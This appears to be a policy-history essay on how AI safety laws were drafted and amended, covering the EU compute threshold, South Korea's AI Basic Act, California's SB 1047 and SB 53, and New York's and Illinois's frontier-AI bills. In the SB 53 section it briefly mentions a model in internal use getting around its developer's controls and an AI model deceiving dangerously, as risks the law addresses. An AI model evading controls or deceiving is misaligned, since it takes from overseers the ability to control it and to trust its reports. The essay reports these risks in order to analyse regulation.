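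The guidelines also had to settle what counts as a general-purpose model. A working paper issued for consultation earlier in 2025 suggested a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The final version uses 10^23, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as typical of a model with a billion parameters trained on a large dataset. The formula gives the same result if the dataset has about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, supplied evidence for the guidelines, but companies also responded to the consultation, and many of them stood to gain from a higher threshold. Either the evidence or the companies' responses could explain the tenfold increase.

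### South Korea's choice

South Korea is a small test of the prediction that legislatures copy from each other. Its AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, sets safety duties for systems above a compute threshold but leaves the number to a presidential decree. Officials drafting the decree in 2025 chose 10^26, the American figure, and added criteria on how advanced and how risky a system is. The Act's category of "high-impact" uses resembles the EU's list of high-risk ones, so South Korea was not simply following one foreign example.

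Trump had already revoked the American order by the time they settled on the number, so it no longer imposed a legal duty they needed to match. This makes it look more like they borrowed the number from a familiar text. But 10^26 is weaker evidence of copying than an odd phrase or a shared mistake would be. Officials who wanted a round power of ten had only two or three realistic options, and a government that wanted to exempt existing models, as the White House had in 2023, could have chosen 10^26 independently.

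## California's SB 1047 in 2024: amendments and veto

SB 1047 borrowed the 10^26 threshold from President Biden's executive order but required much more of developers than reporting. They would have had to test their largest models for catastrophic dangers, follow a written safety plan and be able to shut the models down. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024, and legislators rewrote most of its main provisions before Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

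### From March to August

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis, describes the bill's March 20 text. In that version, a developer's duties depended on whether it made a "positive safety determination". It could do so if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had, or might come close to having, a hazardous capability, such as helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. It had to certify this under penalty of perjury to a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Without a determination, it could still train the model, but only with strong cybersecurity, a shutdown capability and a safety plan, which the bill called a "safety and security protocol".

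A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill required developers to rule out dangers before training a model, even though they could test the model only after training it. The committee's staff replied that developers only had to decide whether they could rule out the dangers beforehand, and that most would probably decide they couldn't.

The determination had become a "limited duty exemption" by June, when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quoted the same complaint more sympathetically. The committee's solution, which was not what the Chamber wanted, was to abolish the exemption so that every covered model would carry the full duties. The committee also required outside audits, which the Future of Life Institute had urged in the spring. Wiener accepted these changes at the June 18 hearing, according to the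 transcript published by CalMatters.

The main concessions to industry came in August. In July, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had written to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, offering to support the bill if legislators replaced "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" with a system that deterred carelessness. On August 15 the committee passed the bill with amendments meant to make it more acceptable to Silicon Valley, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Wiener told Pluribus News that he had accepted some but not all of Anthropic's proposals. The final text is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

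| Provision | March 20 text | Final text | Who asked for the change | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs | Trade associations; Senate Judiciary staff also found the performance test unclear | Bargaining, with some help from existing law |
| Regulator | Frontier Model Division | Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board | Anthropic | Bargaining |
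| Standard of care | "Reasonably exclude" the danger | "Reasonable care" | Anthropic and other critics pressed for the August amendments as a whole | Existing law for the wording, bargaining for the decision |
| Suits before harm | Fines for any violation; court orders only after harm or an imminent threat | Large fines only after harm or an imminent threat; court orders for any violation | Anthropic, for the limit on fines | Bargaining |
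| False statements | Perjury | No perjury clause | Critics of criminal penalties | Bargaining |
| Fine-tuned models | Original developer also had duties for derivative models | New developer takes over at 3 × 10^25 operations, if they cost over $10 million | The Assembly privacy committee, then open-source developers | Technical knowledge for the problem, bargaining for the cost figure |

The changes to the proposed regulator show bargaining most clearly. In June the privacy committee strengthened the Frontier Model Division, giving it power to accredit auditors and adjust the compute threshold, under a new five-member board. Two months later Wiener removed the Division from the bill. Neither the science nor California's administrative law had changed, but Anthropic had objected to the guidance the Division would write. The company got only part of what it wanted. The Government Operations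 Agency kept the power to regulate audits and update the threshold, and the board grew to nine members. Anthropic (2024) wrote again in August, complaining that some pre-harm enforcement survived in "auditing and GovOps".

The amendments weakened the bill's audit clause in one respect and strengthened it in another. Starting in 2028, the June text would have required developers to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a model. The final bill dropped the certificate but required an independent audit every year from 2026.

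### Penalties and missing clauses

The August amendments changed the state's power to sue before a disaster, but did not simply remove it. Under the March version of the bill, the attorney general could seek a fine for any violation, up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Injunctions and orders to shut down or delete a model were available only after harm or when there was an imminent threat to public safety.

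The final bill reversed this arrangement. Fines were now based only on computing costs, and could reach $10 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million in computing. A fine required death, injury, damage, theft or an imminent threat, but an injunction did not require any of these. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explained in his *Guide to SB 1047* (2024), a developer that failed to take reasonable care but caused no disaster would face only an injunction. Anthropic's request explains the limit on fines. The looser rule for injunctions may have come from the Assembly Judiciary Committee, since Wiener had promised in June to work with its members on restructuring enforcement.

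Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that civil penalties would replace perjury for false statements to the authorities. The final text was weaker. It banned false statements about a safety protocol only where they already violated state law, and the large fine still depended on harm or an imminent threat. A developer that lied without causing either would mostly have faced an injunction under the bill, plus any penalties under other laws. There was no technical reason to remove perjury, and consistency with existing law doesn't explain the removal either, since perjury was already a familiar legal tool.

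The final bill also dropped a pricing rule. The March and June texts required frontier developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices, which Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, had defended as a way to help startups compete. The final bill's numbering jumps from section 22604 to 22606, probably because the missing section held the pricing rules. As with the crossed-out passage in the 1838 steamboat bill, the gap doesn't show why the clause was removed.

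### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

The bill's standard changed twice. It went from "reasonably exclude the possibility" to "provide reasonable assurance", as a marked-up draft from the California Legislature shows, and then to "reasonable care" in August.

Reasonable assurance is an auditing term. Accountants give it when they have enough evidence to be highly confident, though not certain, that a company's accounts contain no material error. The June text required a developer's protocol to provide reasonable assurance that the company would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, and to identify tests sufficient to provide that assurance. In 2024, AI developers had nothing comparable to accountants' detailed rules on how much evidence is enough.

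Reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct instead. A company might spend three months testing whether its model can help make biological weapons, and find that it gives little help. Researchers might then show that cheap fine-tuning can bring out abilities that such tests miss, and there may be no reliable test for those abilities. Under reasonable assurance, the company might have to hold the model back, however careful it had been, because its evidence doesn't support the required conclusion. A court applying reasonable care would ask whether a prudent developer who knew all this would have released the model with the same safeguards.

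The second standard is not always easier to meet. If the company skipped a cheap safeguard that would have made the model much safer, a court could find it careless even though the model had passed every test. American judges often explain this with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1947 that a precaution is necessary if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. For a precaution that lowers the probability without removing the danger, P is the amount by which it lowers it. Suppose that another month of testing costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The expected loss falls by $5 million, so reasonable care requires the testing. With frontier models, the difficulty is that nobody knows P with any confidence, so two sensible developers could reach opposite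 answers.

The new wording fitted California law, which already imposed this duty. Section 1714(a) of the state's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause by a lack of "ordinary care or skill", and the Senate Judiciary Committee had listed that section as existing law in the spring. Judges and juries routinely apply this standard, and its requirements can rise as safety practice improves, without an amendment. The final bill required courts to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the company followed it, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. These factors were "relevant but not conclusive". Negligence law treats industry custom the same way, so a court can find a practice negligent even if the whole industry follows it.

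The bill still went further than ordinary negligence, under which a claim requires an injury. Its duties would have applied before anyone was hurt, and the attorney general could have enforced them by injunction. The final text also kept a separate ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban's wording didn't include a standard of care, so even a careful developer might have violated it by releasing a dangerous model.

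Existing law explains the new wording well but not its timing, because the same negligence law was available in February. Wiener adopted the wording only after months of industry pressure, in a package of amendments that responded to Anthropic's letter. Technical uncertainty may also have mattered, since the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, from the bill's campaign site, began its explanation of the change with how models can behave.

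### The joint threshold

In March the bill covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any other model that could be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks. The Senate Judiciary Committee criticised the second test as unclear because nobody had said who would choose the benchmarks. By June 5, amendments had removed that test and added a condition to the first, that the computing cost more than $100 million.

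Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, blames political pressure for the loss of the performance test. The test also had a legal flaw, but a drafter who only wanted clarity could have named benchmarks or let the regulator choose them, so the test's complete removal supports Lindsey's explanation. The cost condition also looks like a political move to reassure startups. Wiener had been telling them that the bill would apply only to models costing over $100 million, and the new condition guaranteed it. The privacy committee stressed that only the legislature could change the figure.

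Because a model had to meet both conditions, falling prices would have taken some models out of the law. Lindsey cites a projection by CNAS that a run of 10^26 operations would cost $155 million in 2024 and $31 million in 2029. If the price falls at a steady rate, the yearly factor is

(31 ÷ 155)^(1/5) ≈ 0.725

so the run gets about 27.5% cheaper each year. It falls below $100 million after t years, where

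155 × 0.725^t = 100, so t = ln(1.55) ÷ ln(1 ÷ 0.725) ≈ 1.4

The bill would thus have stopped covering a training run just above 10^26 operations after about 1.4 years, before 2027, when the regulator could first revise the threshold. Mowshowitz, whom Lindsey also cites, expected this sooner, by the end of 2024.

Larger runs would have stayed covered. In 2029, on the same projection, $100 million would buy about 3.2 × 10^26 operations, so that figure would have become the real threshold. A run of 10^27 operations would have cost $310 million and remained well inside the law. (The bill also adjusted the $100 million for inflation, which would have raised the threshold a little more.)

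Lindsey considers this a serious defect because the agency could raise the compute threshold to exempt more models but could never extend the law to a model that cost less than $100 million. Whether it matters depends on where the danger comes from. If the main worry is new abilities that appear first in the largest models, a threshold that rises with spending covers the right companies. If any model that can help design a weapon is dangerous, however old the technique, the law should continue to cover such models as they get cheaper.

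Lindsey's example of falling costs is weaker than it looks. Anthropic reportedly trained Claude 3.7 for a few tens of millions of dollars using slightly less than 10^26 operations, but this claim is second-hand. The bill also would not have covered a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, whatever it cost.

Lindsey's other main criticism is that SB 1047 relied on companies to assess themselves. Meta assured regulators that it protected users' privacy before the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and OpenAI's own tests missed abilities that people found in GPT-4 after its release. These are good reasons to be wary of self-assessment, but the final bill also provided for outside audits, publication of a redacted safety protocol, and protection for employees who reported violations.

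### Responsibility for fine-tuned models

The June 5 text counted a fine-tuned model as new if the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original compute. The privacy committee replaced this with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations (30% of the main threshold), but gave reasons to doubt such a high figure. Leaked specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. According to OpenAI, a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. Someone could therefore alter a model with about one 65-millionth of its original training data, and the first developer would still be responsible for the result.

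The committee let the regulator revise the figure, starting in 2027, as evidence accumulated. In August, Wiener added a condition that no agency could change, which was that the fine-tuning must cost more than $10 million. At the 2024 price in the CNAS projection, 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $46 million, so the new condition excluded nobody at first. It assured open-source developers that fine-tuning costing $10 million or less would remain exempt even if computing became cheaper or the regulator lowered the figure.

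The amendment also seems to have introduced a mistake. It added the $10 million condition both to the definition of a new covered model and to the definition of a derivative, for which the original developer was responsible. Read literally, the bill then treated a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 as neither. That would have left out the cheap modifications that had worried the committee, although a court might have corrected the mistake.

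### Did California need a new law?

Many opponents thought that existing law or forthcoming rules could be enough. The Chamber's coalition wanted California to wait for the federal AI Safety Institute's standards. It also argued that whoever intended harm should be liable, because a developer can't foresee every use. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken American leadership in technology without achieving its goals.

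In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) makes the general case for relying on the common law. He argues that negligence, contract and fraud law apply to every technology, so they don't become obsolete when one changes. He says legislators who write special rules have to guess how the technology will develop. Large companies then shape the rules to suit themselves, and the procedures for changing the rules are so slow that the rules outlast the facts they were based on. He accepts that new law is sometimes sensible, but thinks it should be rare, modest and general.

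Supporters of SB 1047 had answered this argument before Dickinson wrote. Wiener and the bill's sponsors wanted precautions before a disaster, and the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted CNAS's warning that waiting for concrete harm would almost certainly mean regulating too late. Negligence law mostly compensates people after they are harmed. It deters less when a company could cause more damage than it can pay for, and victims may struggle to prove carelessness if the company never had to record its tests. The history of steamboats is also evidence against Dickinson's argument, because boilers kept exploding after 1838 even though courts had to presume that the owner was negligent.

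His point about guesswork is harder to answer. The cost condition would have begun to exempt models within two years, according to a projection that was public before legislators adopted the condition. The evidence on corporate influence is mixed. Anthropic plainly shaped the final text, but trade groups for large technology companies, including TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. The Chamber of Progress said it would entrench the biggest developers. Those companies' lobbyists apparently expected to do better without the bill.

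By August the bill's central standard was a common-law one, so the two sides were closer than their arguments made them seem. They still disagreed about whether the state should be able to enforce that standard before an injury occurred.

Some opponents also raised First Amendment objections. In 1999, a federal appeals court treated encryption source code as protected speech, in an opinion it later withdrew. By that reasoning, a limit on publishing an open model might have restricted speech. The duty to publish a safety protocol might have been compelled speech. In September 2024, before Newsom decided on the bill, the same court held that California probably couldn't force social media companies to report on how they moderated certain kinds of content. Supporters could reply that a model's parameters are numbers that make software work, and that SB 1047 restricted models because of what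 they could do, whatever ideas they expressed. This argument is stronger for the release of models than for published protocols, but no court had to decide either question because Newsom vetoed the bill.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the final version 49 to 15, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, and the Senate approved it the next day, August 29. Newsom vetoed it a month later for a mainly technical reason. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and held large models to strict standards even for basic tasks.

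Newsom's criticism has some force, because nothing in the bill would have covered a small model trained specifically to help with weapons. But he also asked for rules that keep pace with the technology, and he did not mention that the bill would have let an agency revise the compute threshold every year from 2027, with the approval of a nine-member board that included five of the governor's appointees. The performance test that legislators dropped by June would have covered smaller models with broad abilities, but not the specialised ones he described.

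Both sides explained the veto in more political terms. Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support for Accountability* (2024) presented it as a defeat for efforts to hold big technology companies to account. The California Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom and said the bill would have endangered the state's position as the global hub of innovation. Newsom begins his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024), members of his own party, had also written to him with objections on August 15, and four days later they told the Assembly's speaker that substantial problems remained despite the amendments.

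Newsom seems to have cared more about the burden SB 1047 placed on developers than about its use of a size threshold to decide which developers it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which had the same threshold of 10^26 operations and no test for small models or risky settings. But SB 53 required no outside audit, and its maximum fine was $1 million, while SB 1047's would have started at $10 million or more.

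Newsom could still have been sincere about the technical reason, because a crude threshold is easier to accept when it leads only to light duties. He may also have changed his mind between the two bills, since on the day of the veto he enlisted outside experts to advise the state, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

Newsom disagreed with some of the industry's case. In the 30 days before the veto, he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks, which fits his stated preference for regulating particular uses. Lindsey reads the veto as partly a call for federal coordination, but Newsom wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. That contradicted one of the Chamber coalition's main arguments. The letters from those who lobbied him don't show which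 argument persuaded him. Most likely, he wanted some kind of law but would not impose duties this heavy on an industry so important to the state, and the threshold gave him a respectable reason to refuse.

Overriding a veto in California takes a two-thirds vote in each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly. SB 1047 had won 49 there, so Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign.

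## California's SB 53 in 2025: from expert report to statute

SB 53 began in early 2025 as a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies and to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Its main safety duties came later. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom had asked three experts to advise the state: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their Joint California Policy Working Group published its final report on June 17, 2025. Senator Wiener then amended the bill to align it more closely with the report (Lima-Strong, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, 2025). Newsom signed the bill on September 29.

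### What the Working Group recommended

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended more disclosure in five areas: how developers get their training data, manage risks, protect model weights (a trained model's parameters) and test models before release, and how people use the models afterwards. It relied on an index that scored 14 developers on their openness. On average, they scored 31% for explaining how they reduce risks and 15% for information about their models' effects on society.

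Developers can only disclose what they know, so the Working Group also wanted outsiders to assess the risks. Companies' terms of service often prohibit this kind of research, and a researcher who finds a flaw may be banned or sued. In 2024, over 350 researchers and advocates had signed a letter asking for legal protection for good-faith testing, known as a safe harbour, and the Working Group supported the idea.

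The expert report recommended requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily, starting with a narrow list of harms. It suggested that legislators consider protecting employees who report dangerous conduct even if the conduct is legal. It advised against basing thresholds on training compute alone, cautioned against the usual measures of company size, and recommended a way to change both the threshold values and what they measure.

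The table compares this advice with the bill. The signed Act has the same terms as the September 5 text on every point listed.

| Point | Working Group, June | July 8 text | After the July committee amendments | September 5 text and signed Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Disclose how the developer manages risk | Publish a plan "in specific detail" | Also state which capabilities trigger action | Publish a more general plan and comply with it |
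| Outside checks | Independent assessment; safe harbour for researchers | Disclose any use of third parties | Annual audit from 2030 | Disclose any use of third parties |
| Incidents | Developers must report, users may | Developers report to the attorney general within 15 days; the public may report | Also 24-hour notice of imminent danger | Same deadlines, but reports go to the Office of Emergency Services |
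| Whistleblowers | Consider covering dangers that break no law | Employees and contractors | The same | Employees in safety roles |
| Who is covered | Compute not to be used alone; caution about company size | Developers above 10^26 operations | Also revenue above $100 million | Basic duties above 10^26; full duties also need revenue above $500 million |
| Updating the scope | Able to change numbers and measures | Attorney general, by regulation | The same | Department of Technology advises the legislature |
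| Internal use | Oversight before release as well as after | Publish risk assessments | The same | Send confidential summaries to the state |
| Maximum fine | No figure | Left blank | $10,000 to $10 million, depending on the breach | $1 million |

### The audit

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) proposed the audit clause in its July 16 analysis. Each large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would report on whether the company had substantially complied with its own safety plan, and on any part of the plan that was too unclear to check. The attorney general would get a summary.

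The committee's staff quoted the Working Group at length and compared companies that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams. They also acknowledged the technical problem, raised in comments on the Working Group's March draft, that there were few qualified evaluators and no agreed standards for them to apply. The committee therefore delayed the audit duty until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow.

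The proposed audits followed the expert advice only loosely. The Working Group praised outside evaluators partly because there are thousands of them and they have no contract with the developer. Under the bill, developers would have hired the auditors, who would have checked whether the company followed its plan, not whether its models were dangerous. A safe harbour for researchers would have followed the report more closely, but no version of the bill in the table included one.

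The audit clause was in SB 53 for about six weeks. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published in early September, reports that the clause was removed the previous week. The bill left the Assembly Appropriations Committee on August 29, after the committee considered it and about 260 others in secret.

The immaturity of auditing is a poor explanation for the deletion, because the 2030 start date had already dealt with it. Saving public money isn't a good explanation either, since developers would have paid the auditors. In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) put the missing audit first in a list of changes made "to address opposition concerns". Bargaining is therefore the best explanation, although it isn't clear who asked for the change. The main trade associations had sent their July letter before the committee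 proposed audits, and the clause had gone by the time they wrote again in September. (A bill in Illinois later brought back the idea.)

### The revenue test

The July 8 text covered every developer that had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The committee added a second condition, annual revenue above $100 million, to spare startups. It took the revenue figure from a proposal Anthropic had published on July 7. It justified the condition by citing the Working Group's view that training compute works best as a first filter.

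The Working Group had warned against this kind of test. A small company can build a powerful model, as DeepSeek had shown, while a revenue test may cover a huge company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. But the group also accepted in its report that a test based on revenue or staff numbers might be appropriate if the aim was to protect startups. The committee had that aim, so it could find support for the test in the report. The trade associations quoted the report's warning to oppose the test.

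The increase to $500 million had no technical basis in the report or in either committee analysis. It also came with a change that makes the effect less simple than it looks. In July, a company had to pass both tests before it had any duties. The September text split developers into two groups:

- A company with a qualifying model and revenue of $300 million would have had full duties under the July version. Under the Act it has only to publish a short report on each new model, report incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk and respect the whistleblower rules.
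- A company with the same kind of model and revenue of $50 million would have had no duties in July. Under the Act it has the same basic duties as the first company.

The second change moved the law closer to the Working Group's advice, because a small developer of a powerful model is no longer entirely exempt. But the fines apply only to large developers, so the state has much less power to make a small one comply. San Francisco Public Press named five companies that met both tests when Newsom signed the bill: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

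The committee listed the higher figure among the changes made in response to the opposition, but the trade associations had publicly objected to any use of company size in the bill. Presumably someone wanted more companies to be exempt from the full duties, but the published letters don't show who.

### Models used only inside a company

Developers often use a new model internally before releasing it, for example to write software or help with research. If the model can get around the company's controls, it could do serious damage while still in internal use, and a law that applies only at release would not cover this danger. The Working Group noted that rules for risky biological research apply inside the laboratory, whether or not anyone publishes the results, and thought oversight of AI should also cover internal testing.

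The July version of the bill would have required developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, on a schedule each company chose. The final version instead requires large developers to send summaries of these assessments to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't read the results, but a company's published framework must still describe how it manages these risks.

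The trade associations had compared detailed disclosure to a bank publishing the location of its security cameras. The cybersecurity worry is reasonable, but it doesn't justify hiding everything, since the July text already let companies redact sensitive details. The Working Group's advice could support either version. It preferred public disclosure in many cases because journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm, but accepted that some information should go only to the government.

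The change probably reflects both a security concern and pressure from companies. The associations still objected that quarterly summaries were too frequent and that the state might not keep them secure. The legislature kept the requirement that companies report internal risks, although it had given way to industry on who could read the reports.

### The last weeks of drafting

Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told San Francisco Public Press that the changes came from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said Anthropic had provided technical assistance and Wiener had held talks with TechNet, a trade group. On September 17, Wiener said he couldn't recall many of the details. When the newspaper asked his staff why they had made the amendments and who had worked on individual edits, a spokesperson replied,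 "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions."

The trade associations' July letter fills part of the gap. In it, they asked for many specific changes that appeared by September. They objected to the attorney general's power to redefine who was covered, and legislators removed it. They said that "scheme, or course of conduct" made the definition of catastrophic risk too broad, and the final definition covers only a single incident. They asked for an intent requirement in the ban on false statements and got an exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith. They also wanted the law to exclude publicly available information, federal operations and minor contributions to a harm, and the September text did so for all three.

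So many matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, but the letter doesn't fully explain how the Act treats contractors. The associations disliked calling contractors "employees" and suggested a new term that would still protect both employees and contractors. The final text dropped contractors, so the Act's whistleblower rules don't protect outside testers. Either someone asked for more than the associations did, or the drafters chose a simpler solution.

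The exclusion for public information also had expert support. The Working Group had recommended that legislators focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. That advice was available before July 8, but the exclusion appeared only after the associations quoted it to Wiener, so the associations seem to have got the experts' argument into the bill.

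OpenAI made a similar request outside the committee process. On August 11, it asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, Transformer reported. The September text included a much narrower version, which lets the Office of Emergency Services accept equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents. OpenAI's request came first, but it may not have led to the clause, because the Working Group had also recommended reducing duplicate obligations.

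A late change made the incident rules much weaker. The July text required a report whenever someone stole a model's weights or gained unauthorised access to them. The Act requires a report of theft on that ground only if it results in death or injury. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told San Francisco Public Press that a thief with full control of a model can train away its safeguards. A report made only after someone is hurt may come too late to help. The Working Group had recommended starting with a narrow definition of incidents, which may have made this change easier to defend, but it did not suggest ignoring thefts that had not yet hurt anybody.

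The lower maximum fine was a less straightforward concession. The July amendments set a limit of $10,000 for an unknowing violation that endangered nobody, and gave the company 30 days to correct a first offence. For a company that knowingly created a serious danger, the limit was $1 million for the first violation and $10 million for the second. The final version has a single limit of $1 million, with the amount depending on severity. This cut the maximum for the worst repeat offenders but raised it for minor violations, and the associations complained that a paperwork error could now cost $1 million.

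The Act imposes fines for breaking its rules, such as by failing to report an incident. *San Francisco Public Press* calculated that the maximum fine for a disaster with 50 victims comes to $20,000 per life, which is misleading because the fine is not a penalty for the deaths themselves. The Act created no new liability for harm, but victims can still sue under other laws.

These changes as a group mostly gave opponents what they wanted, but the record rarely identifies who was responsible for a particular clause. Anthropic proposed a test similar to the revenue clause and later gave technical help, but that doesn't establish that it wrote the clause. Technical help might mean drafting a clause or pointing out that a definition doesn't match how engineers train models. It is also unclear whether the governor's staff demanded an end to the audits or Wiener gave them up in advance because he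 expected a veto.

The reduction from 100 to 50 deaths in the definition of catastrophic risk is slightly better documented. *San Francisco Public Press* dates it to September 5, but the committee's marked-up text from July already includes it. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had asked Wiener at a hearing where the figure of 100 came from, so she probably influenced the change. Expert advice doesn't seem to have determined the number, since Mebust said, "We had to pick a number."

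The Assembly passed the bill by 57 votes to 7 on September 12, the day before the Senate's final vote.

### From voluntary commitments to duties

Several leading developers had already promised to write safety plans, including under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, described SB 53 as codifying such commitments. Anthropic supported the bill partly for this reason. It told legislators in a letter that the requirements matched what it and many competitors already did, and warned that without a law, companies might cut back on safety to compete.

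The Act makes a company's promises enforceable but lets the company decide most of what it promises. Suppose a large developer commits in its framework to testing, before release, whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons. If it skips the test, the attorney general can now seek a fine, whereas before the Act the developer would have faced little more than criticism. The developer can still remove the test from its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

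A company therefore has some incentive to promise little or to write vaguely. The audit in the July text would have exposed vague plans, but the final text removed it and dropped the requirement to describe the plan "in specific detail". The final text did add an explicit duty to comply with the framework, whereas the July text said only that developers must "implement" their plans. Transformer also suggests that published plans could help courts decide what counts as reasonable care in later lawsuits, even though SB 53 contains no such standard.

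Existing whistleblower law shaped another part of the Act. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code already protected employees who report violations of the law, and the attorney general ran a hotline for them. The trade associations argued that this was enough. But the Working Group pointed out that releasing a model without the tests that company policy requires might be dangerous but legal, so an employee who reported it might have no protection.

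SB 53 fills this gap in two ways. It protects certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. The phrase closely resembles one in the federal Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which the Working Group had used as its model. The July text had referred only to activities that "pose a catastrophic risk", so the late changes brought this clause closer to established law. SB 53 also makes it illegal for a large developer to depart from its framework. Section 1102.5 should therefore protect any employee who reports such a departure, including employees outside the safety roles that the new rules cover.

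### Did the experts set the form?

The details of the July text are the best evidence that the experts shaped SB 53. The Working Group had proposed three practical tests for a threshold: how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how easy the threshold is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The July bill directed the attorney general to consider nearly the same three points, in the same order. It also combined mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from the public, as the Working Group had recommended. The bill's sponsors wrote to the committee to explain which passages of the Working Group's report each part of the bill followed.

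But the report may instead have justified a law that was already politically possible. SB 1047 had included safety plans, audits, whistleblower protection and CalCompute. Transformer observed that the Working Group, whose co-leader Fei-Fei Li had opposed SB 1047, mostly recommended the policies Newsom had just vetoed and did not seriously discuss legal liability. The report took no position on any bill, and its advice was broad enough for both supporters and opponents of SB 53 to quote.

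The provisions that survived support this second reading. Legislators kept the duty to publish safety plans and test results, which the main companies had largely accepted already. They dropped outside audits and never adopted the researchers' safe harbour, either of which would have let outsiders check the companies' claims. They also left out the recommendation on how people use the models, the area where the index had found developers most secretive. Incident reporting is the exception, because there the Act went beyond existing practice. Senator Scott Wiener's office described the duty to report dangerous deception by a model as the first of its kind in the world.

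The two readings are compatible if they apply to different stages. The experts influenced the July design, and bargaining then decided which parts of it became law. The report probably also helped the bill pass, because Newsom had demanded a law based on evidence and would have found it awkward to reject one that followed his own experts. Without the report, California might still have enacted a disclosure law much like SB 53, since Anthropic was proposing one by July, but it seems less likely that the law would have had the same incident-reporting system.

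## New York and Illinois, 2025–2026: copying and changing California's text

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California finished SB 53. The June version resembled California's vetoed SB 1047. By March 2026 New York had replaced much of it with text from SB 53. Illinois then combined wording from both states and added the annual outside audit that California had dropped.

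### New York rewrites its own law

Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE on December 19, 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it through a chapter amendment, a second bill that makes the changes agreed with the governor at signing. This practice gives New York governors a lot of influence over details, because legislators who refuse the changes risk losing the whole bill. Legislators introduced the amendment on January 6, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by three lawyers at the firm Wiley. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

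| Point | New York, June 2025 | California, SB 53 | New York, final | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has full duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as catastrophic | 100 or more | More than 50 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
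| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Whistleblower rules | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside audit | No | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
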